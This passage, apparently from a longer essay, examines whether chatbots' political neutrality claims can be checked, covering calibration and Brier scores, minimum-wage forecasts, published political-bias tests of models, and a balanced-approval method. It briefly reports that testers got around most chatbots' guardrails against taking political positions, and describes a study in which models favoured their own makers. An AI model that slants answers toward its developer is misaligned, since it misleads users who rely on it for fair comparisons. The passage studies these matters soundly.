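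The model that always says 55% is giving the base rate, the overall share of claims that are true, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which claims to believe. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) makes the same point about a forecaster who gives every match the long-run average. A chatbot could attach the same middling probability to every disputed claim about the economy, and its expected calibration error might be very low. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* suggests that a useful forecaster's resolution should at least be larger than its reliability term, a standard this chatbot would fail.

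The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a model has good reason to give a claim a 55% probability but says 70% to sound more authoritative, its expected score worsens from 0.2475 to 0.27. Any other departure from 55% would also worsen the expected score.

Real models use many different confidence levels, so testers have to group nearby ones into bins, and the measured calibration can depend on where the bins begin and end. Pavlovic shows this with nine predictions. Increasing the number of bins from five to ten leaves half of them empty and two with a single prediction each.

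### Keeping score of the experts

In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began checking political experts' forecasts against events, as doctors could check an electroencephalogram reading against the patient's condition. The experts had credentials and fluent explanations, but hardly anyone had counted how often they were right.

Tetlock's first large study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on questions such as whether multi-ethnic states would stay stable and how fast emerging markets would grow (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that events the experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s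 Expert Political Judgment*, knowing a subject well raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy, and simple rules that extended recent trends outperformed the experts.

The better forecasters came from more than one political camp. In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Tetlock writes that what experts think "matters far less than how they think". He calls the weaker group hedgehogs, because they explained everything with one big idea, and the stronger group foxes, because they drew on many small ones. The hedgehogs said "moreover" more often than "however", according to Cato Unbound, while the foxes were happy to say "maybe". Television producers tended to prefer the hedgehogs.

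Tetlock had to score experts' forecasts to find out that the ones who hedged tended to be more accurate, so hedging alone is a weak reason to trust an expert. It is even weaker evidence of accuracy in a chatbot, because a developer can train a model to say "however" without making it any more accurate.

Some people are consistently good at forecasting. From 2011 to 2013, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team won. Each year it put its top 2% of forecasters into elite groups. These "supers" did not fall back towards the average, although one expert had predicted that they soon would because they had just been lucky. Tetlock and colleagues also report that the team's forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters.

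A track record is evidence of reliability even when nobody can explain the judgments behind it. The astronomers who trained networks to sort galaxies could not get explanations from them, but they could count the mistakes. The record does have to be long, though. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that before the 2016 US election, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning and the most overconfident gave her 95% or more. Her defeat gives the first group a Brier penalty of 0.49 and the second at least 0.90. But this one result does not prove that 70% was wrong, because a calibrated forecaster's 70% favourites lose three times in ten.

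### Disagreeing with the authorities

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats calibration as one component of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", including when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also admit when it does not know something and not convey more or less confidence than it has.

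That last requirement is about sincerity, which is different from calibration. A model could faithfully report its confidence and still be wrong far more often than that confidence implies. Many AI systems need further adjustment after training before their probabilities are reasonably calibrated, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026).

There is a good argument for letting a model disagree with official bodies, since they can be slow to revise their views, and a model that only repeats them will repeat their mistakes. The minimum wage is one topic where it might disagree. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that raising it to $17 would increase pay by $238 billion over ten years but that workers would lose $86 billion through reduced employment, about 36% of the gain. Dube and Zipperer's median estimate implies a loss of only about 13%. The two figures are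 not exactly comparable, but a model that weighed all the evidence could reasonably settle somewhere between them.

The danger is that a model will depart from official advice confidently and be wrong. A record of its accuracy would be most valuable in these cases. A developer could keep a separate tally of cases in which the model disagreed with an official body and the facts later became clear. If the official body was usually right, the model should have deferred more.

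A calibrated model should sound confident when the evidence is strong. Telling a parent that scientists are divided on whether vaccines cause autism would be underconfident as well as falsely balanced.

### Putting odds on the minimum wage

Official forecasters already attach probabilities to parts of the minimum wage question. In 2019, the Congressional Budget Office's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* gave a median estimate that a $15 minimum wage would leave 1.3 million workers jobless in 2025. It gave about a two-thirds chance that the number would be between roughly zero and 3.7 million.

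The shape of the uncertainty matters as well as its middle. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reported that the budget office's average estimate for the $17 proposal is 700,000 lost jobs, but its median is 500,000. The average is higher because there is a significant chance of very large losses. A chatbot that gives only the 700,000 figure leaves out that the budget office considers losses equally likely to be above or below 500,000.

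A model has to break the question into claims precise enough to be right or wrong before it can assign its own probabilities. "A rise to $17 would eliminate some jobs" is too vague, since a net loss of one job would make it true. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Claim about a rise to $17 in yearly steps | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistics will show fewer restaurant jobs two years after the first step than before it | 20% | The published figures |
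| At least 100,000 fewer people will have jobs than if the minimum had not risen | 75% | An estimate, which economists may dispute |
| At least 1 million fewer people will have jobs than if it had not risen | 25% | An estimate, which economists may dispute |
| Low-wage workers as a group will earn more in total than if it had not risen | 90% | An estimate, which economists may dispute |
| The extra pay is worth the lost jobs | None given | Nothing anyone could observe |

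A forecast of restaurant employment is the easiest to score but the least useful, because employment could grow with the population even if the higher wage had cost thousands of jobs. All of these forecasts are also conditional on Congress passing the increase. Congress never passed the $15 minimum, so nobody will find out whether the 2019 range would have contained the true figure.

### Whether the trade is worth it

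After the model has given its odds on jobs and pay, the user may still ask, "So should we do it?" The model could decline to give a probability and say that the answer depends on the user's values, and that its forecasting record has no bearing on them. This reply is honest and contains no forecast to score, but it leaves the user without an answer, which some will find evasive.

A model could instead forecast what informed people would conclude. For example, it might give a 65% chance that most of a random panel of 500 voters would support the $17 minimum after a weekend of hearing both sides. Anyone who convened the panel could score that forecast, and a model that made many such forecasts would build up a record. Pavlovic describes a similar approach for images that people label differently. Researchers can check whether the model's probabilities match the share of people who chose each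 label, instead of treating the majority's label as the truth.

But a forecast of opinion does not show who is right. In 1850, a well-calibrated forecast would have been that most educated men would oppose votes for women. A reader could easily take "65% of informed people would agree" to mean "this is probably the right thing to do". The forecast is also impossible to score if it predicts what an imaginary panel would think after perfect reflection.

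The remaining option is to report moral uncertainty, for example "I am 60% confident that the trade is worth making". Anthropic's constitution encourages something like this. It treats ethics as an open field of inquiry, more like unsolved problems in physics or mathematics than a settled doctrine, and says that it is possible to try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". (Metaethics asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true at all.)

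Nobody can score the 60%, because no event will show whether the trade was worth making. The word "calibrated" therefore means something weaker here than it does for weather forecasts. Tetlock's opening chapter distinguishes correspondence tests, which compare beliefs with the observable world, from coherence tests, which check whether beliefs are consistent and change in response to evidence. People could still apply the coherence tests. A model that is 60% confident that the increase is right should be 40% confident that it is not, however someone words the question. If it then learns that the job losses would be twice as large, its 60% should normally fall. Passing these tests would show only that the model's view is coherent, since a libertarian and a socialist could both pass them with opposite answers.

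If there are no moral facts, a model's 60% confidence in a moral claim can't be the chance that the claim is true. It is at most a measure of how strongly the model favours one side, and the model should present it as a perspectival claim.

### Questions that never resolve

Many factual disputes never produce an outcome that both sides accept, even after a policy takes effect. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* estimates that California's increase raised fast-food wages by about 7%. A conventional comparison with other places gave an own-wage elasticity of employment of −0.19. Choosing comparison places that more closely matched California's earlier path moved the estimate to −0.04. Across 32 versions of the analysis, estimates ranged from −0.29, a modest loss of jobs, to +0.26, a gain. If a model had given a 75% chance of job losses, these results would not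 establish whether the losses had occurred.

Tetlock knew about this problem from the start. He writes that political disputes depend partly on "hard-to-refute counterfactual claims" about what would have happened under a different policy, and partly on moral claims that are impossible to refute. Experts whose predictions fail can also say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually.

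Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps make "reputational bets", agreeing before the results are in on what would count against them. Before the next state raises its minimum wage, economists on both sides could choose the data, the comparison places and the size of change that would count as a job loss. Models could then forecast the result. Their forecasts would show how well they predict what the agreed method will find, and that method might be flawed. But neither side could reject the method afterwards just because it disliked the answer. Many disputes could not be tested this way, because the camps could not agree on a test or nobody would pay for one.

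### Easy questions and hard ones

Questions that resolve quickly tend to be less contested, so a model can build an impressive record without facing many hard cases. Take the 100 claims the model made at 70% confidence, and add 900 trivial ones that it made with complete confidence and got right, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The expected calibration error falls from 0.15 to 0.015, but the model is just as overconfident about the difficult claims as before.

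*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes another measure, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any confidence bin. In this example it would still be 0.15. This measure helps only when the easy and hard claims have different confidence levels. If the model also gave 70% to some routine economic forecasts on which it was underconfident, that underconfidence could cancel out its overconfidence on disputed ones.

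Defenders of the calibration claim can reply that the record should come from questions that resemble the ones people argue about. Some politically charged forecasts resolve, such as whether inflation will fall within a year of a new tariff. Testers could ask experts to rate how contested each question is, then see whether the model's calibration gets worse as the ratings rise. If it stays good up to the most contested questions that resolve, we have some reason to trust it slightly beyond them. The success of Tetlock's best forecasters from one year to the next is encouraging, but each year's questions were of much the same kind, so that success is weak evidence about a question with no deadline and no agreed answer.

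### Good odds in a slanted answer

A model can be calibrated overall and still favor one side. Suppose it makes 100 claims about the minimum wage, each with 70% confidence. Fifty of them support an increase, and 25 of those are true. The other 50 oppose an increase, and 45 of those are true. In total, 70 of the 100 claims are true, which matches the model's stated confidence. But the model is overconfident by 20 points in the claims that support an increase and underconfident by 20 points in the claims that oppose it.

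Testers can catch this by scoring the two groups of claims separately. This gives calibration an advantage over some other ways of looking for bias, because both sides can see which group the model rated too likely without having to agree on what a balanced answer looks like.

Scoring a model's forecasts doesn't measure what the model leaves out. A chatbot might give accurate odds on lost jobs, higher prices and larger deficits, and never mention that low-paid workers would probably earn more in total. It could still score very well. Anthropic's constitution treats "selective emphasis" as a possible form of deception, even if everything the model says is true.

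One reply is to let supporters and opponents write the questions, so that the model has to give odds on the facts each side considers important. This works in a test, but in an ordinary conversation the model chooses what to bring up. A good calibration record supports the numbers in an answer without showing that they were the right numbers to include, so someone still has to check the model's choice, as they would for a neutrality claim.

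### The authority of a percentage

"I am 73% confident" sounds like the result of a measurement, even when the model has no track record on the subject. A company could add percentages to its chatbot's answers long before it knew whether those percentages were accurate.

Avoiding numbers also has drawbacks. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context. An answer that a higher minimum wage "might" reduce employment can never be wrong, and two readers may take opposite impressions from it. Critics can at least score a percentage. The developer could reduce the risk of false authority by showing the model's record on similar questions next to the percentage, or stating that no record exists.

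Even a well-calibrated probability may not be the best one to show the reader. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous, and practiced with a program that was right 94% of the time. Some saw the program's original probabilities, which were underconfident. Others saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to certainty, and a third group saw only its verdicts. When the novices later worked alone, only those who had seen the underconfident probabilities had become better calibrated. The reliability term of their Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

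The experiment examined what people learned, not whether they relied too much on a particular answer, and it used images of cells, which are very different from political questions. Still, it shows that describing the model accurately and helping the reader can be separate goals. A developer that deliberately understated its model's confidence to teach users caution could no longer claim that the model is calibrated.

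### Building a record that counts

A developer that wanted to claim calibration would have to start with questions whose answers were not in the model's training text, because otherwise the model could recall the outcomes instead of forecasting them. People with opposing views should help write the questions and agree in advance on how to resolve each one.

The record would have to include about 320 of a model's 70% claims for testers to know, to within five percentage points, how often such claims come true, and more if many of them depend on the same event. A hundred forecasts that all depend on whether there is a recession are closer to one forecast than to a hundred. The developer would need a sample this large for each subject on which the model claimed calibration, with separate results for claims that favor each side and for near and distant events. It should publish resolution as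 well as reliability, so that readers can see whether the model did better than someone who always stated the base rate.

Testers should also score what the model says in ordinary conversation. A model might give sensible percentages when asked for them and then tell the next user flatly that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. To score such answers, testers would have to find out how much confidence readers infer from the wording.

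The claim should then go no further than the record supports. Good results on one-year economic forecasts would support the model's odds on next year's restaurant employment. If the model had also stayed calibrated on the most contested questions that testers could resolve, those results would give some indirect support to its 75% estimate on job losses. The results wouldn't support a 60% estimate on whether the losses are worth it. A forecast about the effects of a $17 minimum wage in 2029 can't be checked until then, and by that time the company will probably have replaced the model with one that needs its own record.

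## Do models lean, and is the lean steady enough to declare?

Anyone can ask a chatbot whether the minimum wage should go up and see which side it takes. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have put questions like this to dozens of models. A lean in the answers counts against a claim that the model is neutral. If the lean is inconsistent, it also counts against a claim that the model answers from a particular perspective, because the model has no settled position to describe.

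### Political quizzes

The oldest method is the questionnaire. A tester makes the model rate statements such as "The rich should pay more tax" on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, then converts the ratings into a point on a political map. The best-known map, the Political Compass, has one axis for economics and another for personal freedom. Most models land in its left-libertarian corner. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.3% of placements in an audit of 26 models fell there.

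Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that these placements can be fragile, since models gave different answers when the tester reworded a statement, changed the instruction that forced a choice, or let them reply freely. Refusals also leave gaps in the results. Brookings could easily get around most chatbots' guardrails against taking political positions, but not those of Gemini and Claude.

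### Thirty words per answer

Testers can also let a model answer in its own words and sort the answers by the arguments they contain. In the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one, or both. The table takes its percentages from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and its model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

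| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | One answer | The rest |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, adopting single-payer health care and raising taxes on the wealthy. OpenAI's own example of a good answer on taxes gives each side a paragraph. Grok's one-sided answers nearly cancel out, so its average is close to the middle. But a user who asked it one of these questions had about a 73% chance of getting a one-sided answer.

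The lean was steady under repetition. Schaul asked each question five times, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed about the same.

OpenAI objected that it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic replied that most people don't use Claude this way and that it normally has more space for context. That complaint is fair, since 30 words leave little room for two arguments, though 93% of Gemini's answers included both. The limit mainly shows what a model leaves out first when it can't include everything, which is useful to know about products that often give short answers.

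### The same request from opposite sides

Matched prompts test whether a model treats opposing users alike. A tester asks for an essay defending Republican health policy and another defending the Democrats', then compares the two. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) did this with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded how similar the two responses in each pair were in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's two models scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

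A high score is good evidence that the model would give a restaurant owner and a waiter equally good help with their letters about the minimum wage. It is weak evidence about what the model would tell either of them if asked whether to raise the minimum wage, because a model that can argue both sides equally well may still consistently favor one side in its own answers.

Because Claude was grading Claude, Anthropic checked the grades against those of other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgments in a subsample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The grades were therefore consistent, but two models that learned from much of the same text could miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one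 response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4.

OpenAI used a related design in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 (best) to 1. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was low on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts affected the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

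### Essays on 107 Swedish issues

Before Sweden's election in September 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology studied what models write when asked for a speech, an opinion piece or a social media post (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*). The team combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and worded each combination neutrally, favourably and unfavourably. Six models produced about 148,000 texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the texts on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against, with a separate category for refusals. Two people were to check a sample of 540 texts but had not finished when the paper appeared.

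On neutrally worded prompts, GPT produced mostly balanced text for 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so for nine and wrote mostly one-sided text in favour of 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. The prompts probably explain much of this apparent bias towards approval. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites an argument in favour. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) argues that writing tasks mostly measure whether a model follows instructions, and recommends also testing requests for information and opinions.

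All six models received the same prompts, though, so differences between them are easier to trust. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored +1.22 on making teachers and health workers report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, compared with +0.83 for the others, and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, compared with +0.79. Its answers were more conservative both when that meant supporting a proposal and when it meant opposing one, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the pattern.

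The team also compared the models' average positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though the conservative Moderates were almost as close to Grok. None of the differences in distance remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bastiaan Bruinsma concludes that "it is not possible to say that the models support any party."

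### Why the companies' results look better

OpenAI estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, while Schaul found one-sided left-leaning answers to 80% of questions. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI counted all responses, including recipes and computer code. If 3.9% of them are political, the share that Zu found in public conversations, then 0.01% of all responses is about one political response in 400, which is still far below 80%. Zu's dataset may not match ChatGPT's traffic, however.

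Much of the rest probably comes from what people ask. The political requests Zu found were mostly practical, which gives a model fewer occasions to take sides than a direct question about the electoral college does. OpenAI's figure covers an average day's use, but critics asked what happens when a voter wants a short verdict, which is what Schaul measured. A company that quotes only OpenAI's figure therefore doesn't answer their question.

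The tests also used different model versions and system prompts. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Schaul tested every model through its developer interface (API) and replaced the usual system prompt with instructions about length and style. OpenAI's October evaluation covered GPT-5, whereas Schaul tested GPT-5.5 eight months later. The companies also judged their own models by definitions of bias they had written themselves.

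Outside tests also disagree with one another. GPT was the most one-sided model in Schaul's test but the most balanced in the Swedish test only weeks later. The Swedish test was in another language and covered another country's politics, its answers could be several hundred words long, and the model version may have been different. Grok was to the right of most other models in both tests, so its relative position seems more stable than GPT's.

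Outsiders can investigate such differences only if they can repeat the tests. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, and the Post released its code. OpenAI's post gives a few examples and a simplified version of its grading instructions, which isn't enough to reproduce its scores. Anthropic also covers political even-handedness in a later safety report, so readers can follow its models over time, though the company still designs the test.

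### Where is zero?

Every score in these tests is a distance from some point that the tester treated as neutral.

| Test | What scores as neutral | How an answer can score well and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Political quiz | The middle of the map | Extreme answers in opposite directions cancel out |
| Schaul's short answers | A position from each side | One of the positions has almost no support |
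| Anthropic's matched prompts | Equally good help for both users | The model takes the same side whenever someone asks it directly |
| OpenAI's evaluation | None of the five faults | The answer shares an assumption with the people who wrote the rules |
| Swedish writing tasks | Balanced text | Texts for and against average out, though each user sees only one |

The quiz's zero is especially arbitrary because it depends on which statements the author chose and how strongly they are worded. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models from the Gemma and Qwen families with and without an instruction to answer as a centrist. The instruction barely changed their answers, yet the quiz placed those answers in the libertarian left. The scores alone can't establish whether the models had learned a centre to the left of most people's or the quiz puts its centre too far to the right.

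Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate the objectivity it wants didn't get a perfect score of zero on its scale. A model's score is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the reference answers' score than with zero.

The comparison with Swedish parties has a less obvious problem. The voting guides score each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be

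distance = average of |0 − party's position|

A balanced model's distance from a party would equal the average strength of the party's positions, which must lie between 1 and 2. The model would therefore look closest to whichever party most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree". All the measured distances fall between 1.45 and 1.92, so the models' apparent closeness to the Social Democrats may partly reflect how mildly that party answered.

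The political centre also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American test, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Swedish politics is generally further left on taxes and welfare, so the same essay could count as left-wing in Ohio and unremarkable in Gothenburg. Universities can also announce similar results in opposite ways. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a study that gave several models statements from Danish candidate tests and found the models centrist or left of centre. The university announced that chatbots are biased, while Chalmers announced that most models stay near the middle, which is where the ones it tested usually ended up.

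A nonzero lean score can reflect bias or accuracy, depending on the kind of question. Suppose a quiz asks whether a higher minimum wage destroys large numbers of jobs. A model that says no is scored as left-leaning, but it has a respectable factual reason if it is relying on Dube and Zipperer's median estimate. Testers could separate bias from accuracy by scoring the model's factual claims against outcomes, or against evidence that both sides accept, and measuring its lean only on the remaining questions.

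Accuracy can't justify a lean on the value part of a question. No measurement shows that the president should be elected by popular vote, so GPT-5.5's endorsement of that reform was a preference, however well informed. Balanced answers aren't always good either. Gemini gave both sides even when Schaul asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and it was the only model to make a case for conquest. By the test's standard, Gemini's answer was the neutral one, but many readers would call it false balance. Other researchers avoid choosing the standard themselves by asking people on opposing sides to rate the answers.

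### How far an instruction can move a model

Bućan and colleagues measured how much instructions change models' quiz answers. They gave seven models 70 statements, first with no special instructions and then with each of 12 political personas, ranging from moderate to extreme. Each persona was a paragraph or more of system prompt telling the model what it believed. With ten repetitions, this produced 63,700 answers. The personas accounted for about 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis. The choice of model accounted for less than 3% on either.

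These percentages depend heavily on the study's design. Suppose two models score 60 and 64 on a 100-point scale without a persona, and both move to about 95 under a left-wing persona and about 10 under a right-wing one. The personas then explain nearly all the variation. Without them, only the four-point difference remains, and the choice of model explains all of it. The audit of 26 models was roughly like the case without personas, because it kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording. The choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in that audit. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their high figure for personas is partly a result of choosing personas from across the political map.

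Starting points can also make models look easier to push in one direction than the other. The extreme right-wing economic persona moved models by 52 points on average and the left-wing one by 38, but most models started on the left and had further to go to reach the right-wing target. The models ended about 11 points from the right-wing target and 8 from the left-wing one.

A model that can play a hardline authoritarian on request may still have a steady default, so this experiment does little to weaken a perspectival claim about how a model answers without such instructions. It does limit where the claim applies. A business can write a persona into its system prompt, and a chatbot's memory of past conversations may create something similar without anyone having written it. Adam Johnson, whose chatbot had information about which Republicans he liked, might then learn very little about the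 answers he gets from the lean that a developer measured in the unsteered model.

Ordinary wording is a gentler and more relevant test. *Templated or fully synthetic?* finds that when people ask for information or an opinion in slanted terms, the answers tend to move towards the user's side, but only within limits set by the model's own stance on the topic. One stance, opposition to whoever had started a military operation, persisted whatever the user thought. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) offers a useful threshold, counting a reversal when changing only a contested term moves the answer across the political midpoint. A lean is not worth declaring if it reverses when a user writes "job-killing mandate" instead of "living wage".

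The evidence supports declaring a model's lean on particular topics rather than giving it a single label. Bućan and colleagues cite research in which a moderate overall score concealed extreme positions on individual issues. "Centrist" would describe such a model poorly, and a Swedish user would have learned less about Grok from the label "left of centre" than from its answers on migration and gender. A developer could honestly report that its model takes a harder line on migration than its rivals and usually argues one side when asked for an essay. It would have to state the version, language and type of request it tested, because GPT's results changed so much between the American and Swedish tests.

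### Training text and the people who choose it

Commercial developers rarely let outsiders inspect their training text, so Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), they classified large random samples of documents by political orientation. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the predominant stance in the data correlated strongly with the models' positions on policy issues. The correlation is consistent with models absorbing their leans from text, but showing that the text was the cause would require an experiment, such as training the same model on a different mixture.

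A model's lean also varies with where it was developed. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2024) compared how favourably models described prominent political figures. Favourability differed between models from different parts of the world, and could differ between languages for the same model. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) examined articles written by eight models and found that those by Chinese models leaned more towards socialism on economics. Country of origin involves differences in language, law, training text and company policy, and neither comparison shows which of these mattered most.

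Developers don't always get the political lean they intend. Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles, but half of Arya's answers in Schaul's test were wholly left-leaning. Musk had more success with Grok, and Moa Johansson of the Swedish team connects this to his stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

### Loyal models and disguised sources

A model can also favour the company that made it, which no left-right test would detect. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, put about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, and less flattering words with their rivals. The preference disappeared when the researchers queried the models through an API, where models often didn't identify themselves correctly.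 When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, its preference switched to the competitor. The models showed similar favouritism when they evaluated job candidates and proposals for security software.

Many political tests, including Schaul's, the Swedish team's and Bućan and colleagues', use an API. Testing that way would have hidden this lean. A town councillor comparing software for schools would be using the finished chatbot, which usually does have information about which company made it. To measure the effect, testers could ask each chatbot about every AI company, on matters such as safety records or regulation, and check whether it describes its own maker most favourably.

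Other leans enter through the sources a chatbot finds online. In September 2026, Politico Magazine published an audit of seven chatbots by analysts at NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites. The analysts asked election questions involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on each side. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. Readers could not have guessed from the name of one site, The Alaska Navigator, that it belongs to a Republican-aligned group.

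Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's analysts as saying that voters get "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". NewsGuard has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its questions targeted partisan sites, so ordinary election questions probably turn up those sites less often. ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 70.8% of answers and Grok in 29.2%, but the rankings are rough because each figure appears to rest on just 24 answers.

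Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks had published much more during that period, so the difference may reflect what was available rather than a preference in the chatbots. The effect on the reader is similar either way. OpenAI left web search out of its 2025 evaluation, so a version of ChatGPT could have earned an excellent score and still based its summary of an Alaska Senate race on a campaign group's website.

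## Do people on opposing sides accept the same answer as fair?

Every test of political lean needs a neutral point, and testers disagree about where to put it. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed letting the people on each side of a dispute judge whether an answer is fair. If supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage both accept an answer as fair, testers don't have to locate the political centre.

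In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) set aside the word "objectivity" as "not a coherent enough concept to be useful". Any answer about the minimum wage leaves out most of the facts, and an instruction to be objective doesn't specify which ones to keep or how to interpret them. Stray also rejected the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because a chatbot trained that way would have to hide the most persuasive evidence.

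The proposal borrows from Wikipedia, whose test for neutrality is whether the main participants in a dispute can agree that an article presents their views accurately, even if they disagree with one another. Stray would likewise ask people about an answer, "does it fairly represent your view, among others?" People can say yes to that more easily than they can say it is the answer they wanted.

### How to find the answer of maximum equal approval

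Testers first show several answers to people on each side and record each side's approval as a score from 0 to 1. They then discard any answer if another one would raise approval on one side without lowering it on the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. Finally, the testers choose the answer on the frontier with the most equal scores:

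chosen answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. The table applies the method to three invented answers about the minimum wage.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A argues for an increase and admits some job losses | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes |
| B gives each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
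| C says the issue is complicated and gives few arguments | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | No |

C has equal scores, but both sides prefer B, so C is not on the frontier and drops out before the gaps are compared. B then beats A. Without the frontier, the method would favor answers that both sides dislike equally.

The method can still favour an answer that lowers one side's approval a lot to raise the other's slightly. Suppose a fourth answer scored 0.80 with supporters and 0.65 with opponents. B would still win, although supporters would lose 12 points of approval and opponents would gain only one. Stray defends equal approval partly by appeal to Rawls's concern for the worst-off, but someone who cared about total approval would choose the fourth answer. The definition therefore rests on a view about fairness, even though it doesn't require assuming a political centre.

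### Testing the definition on 20 issues

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and a $15 federal minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. One was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" They named the resulting dataset PARETO.

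Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of up to about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer with equally long paragraphs for the two sides and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs.

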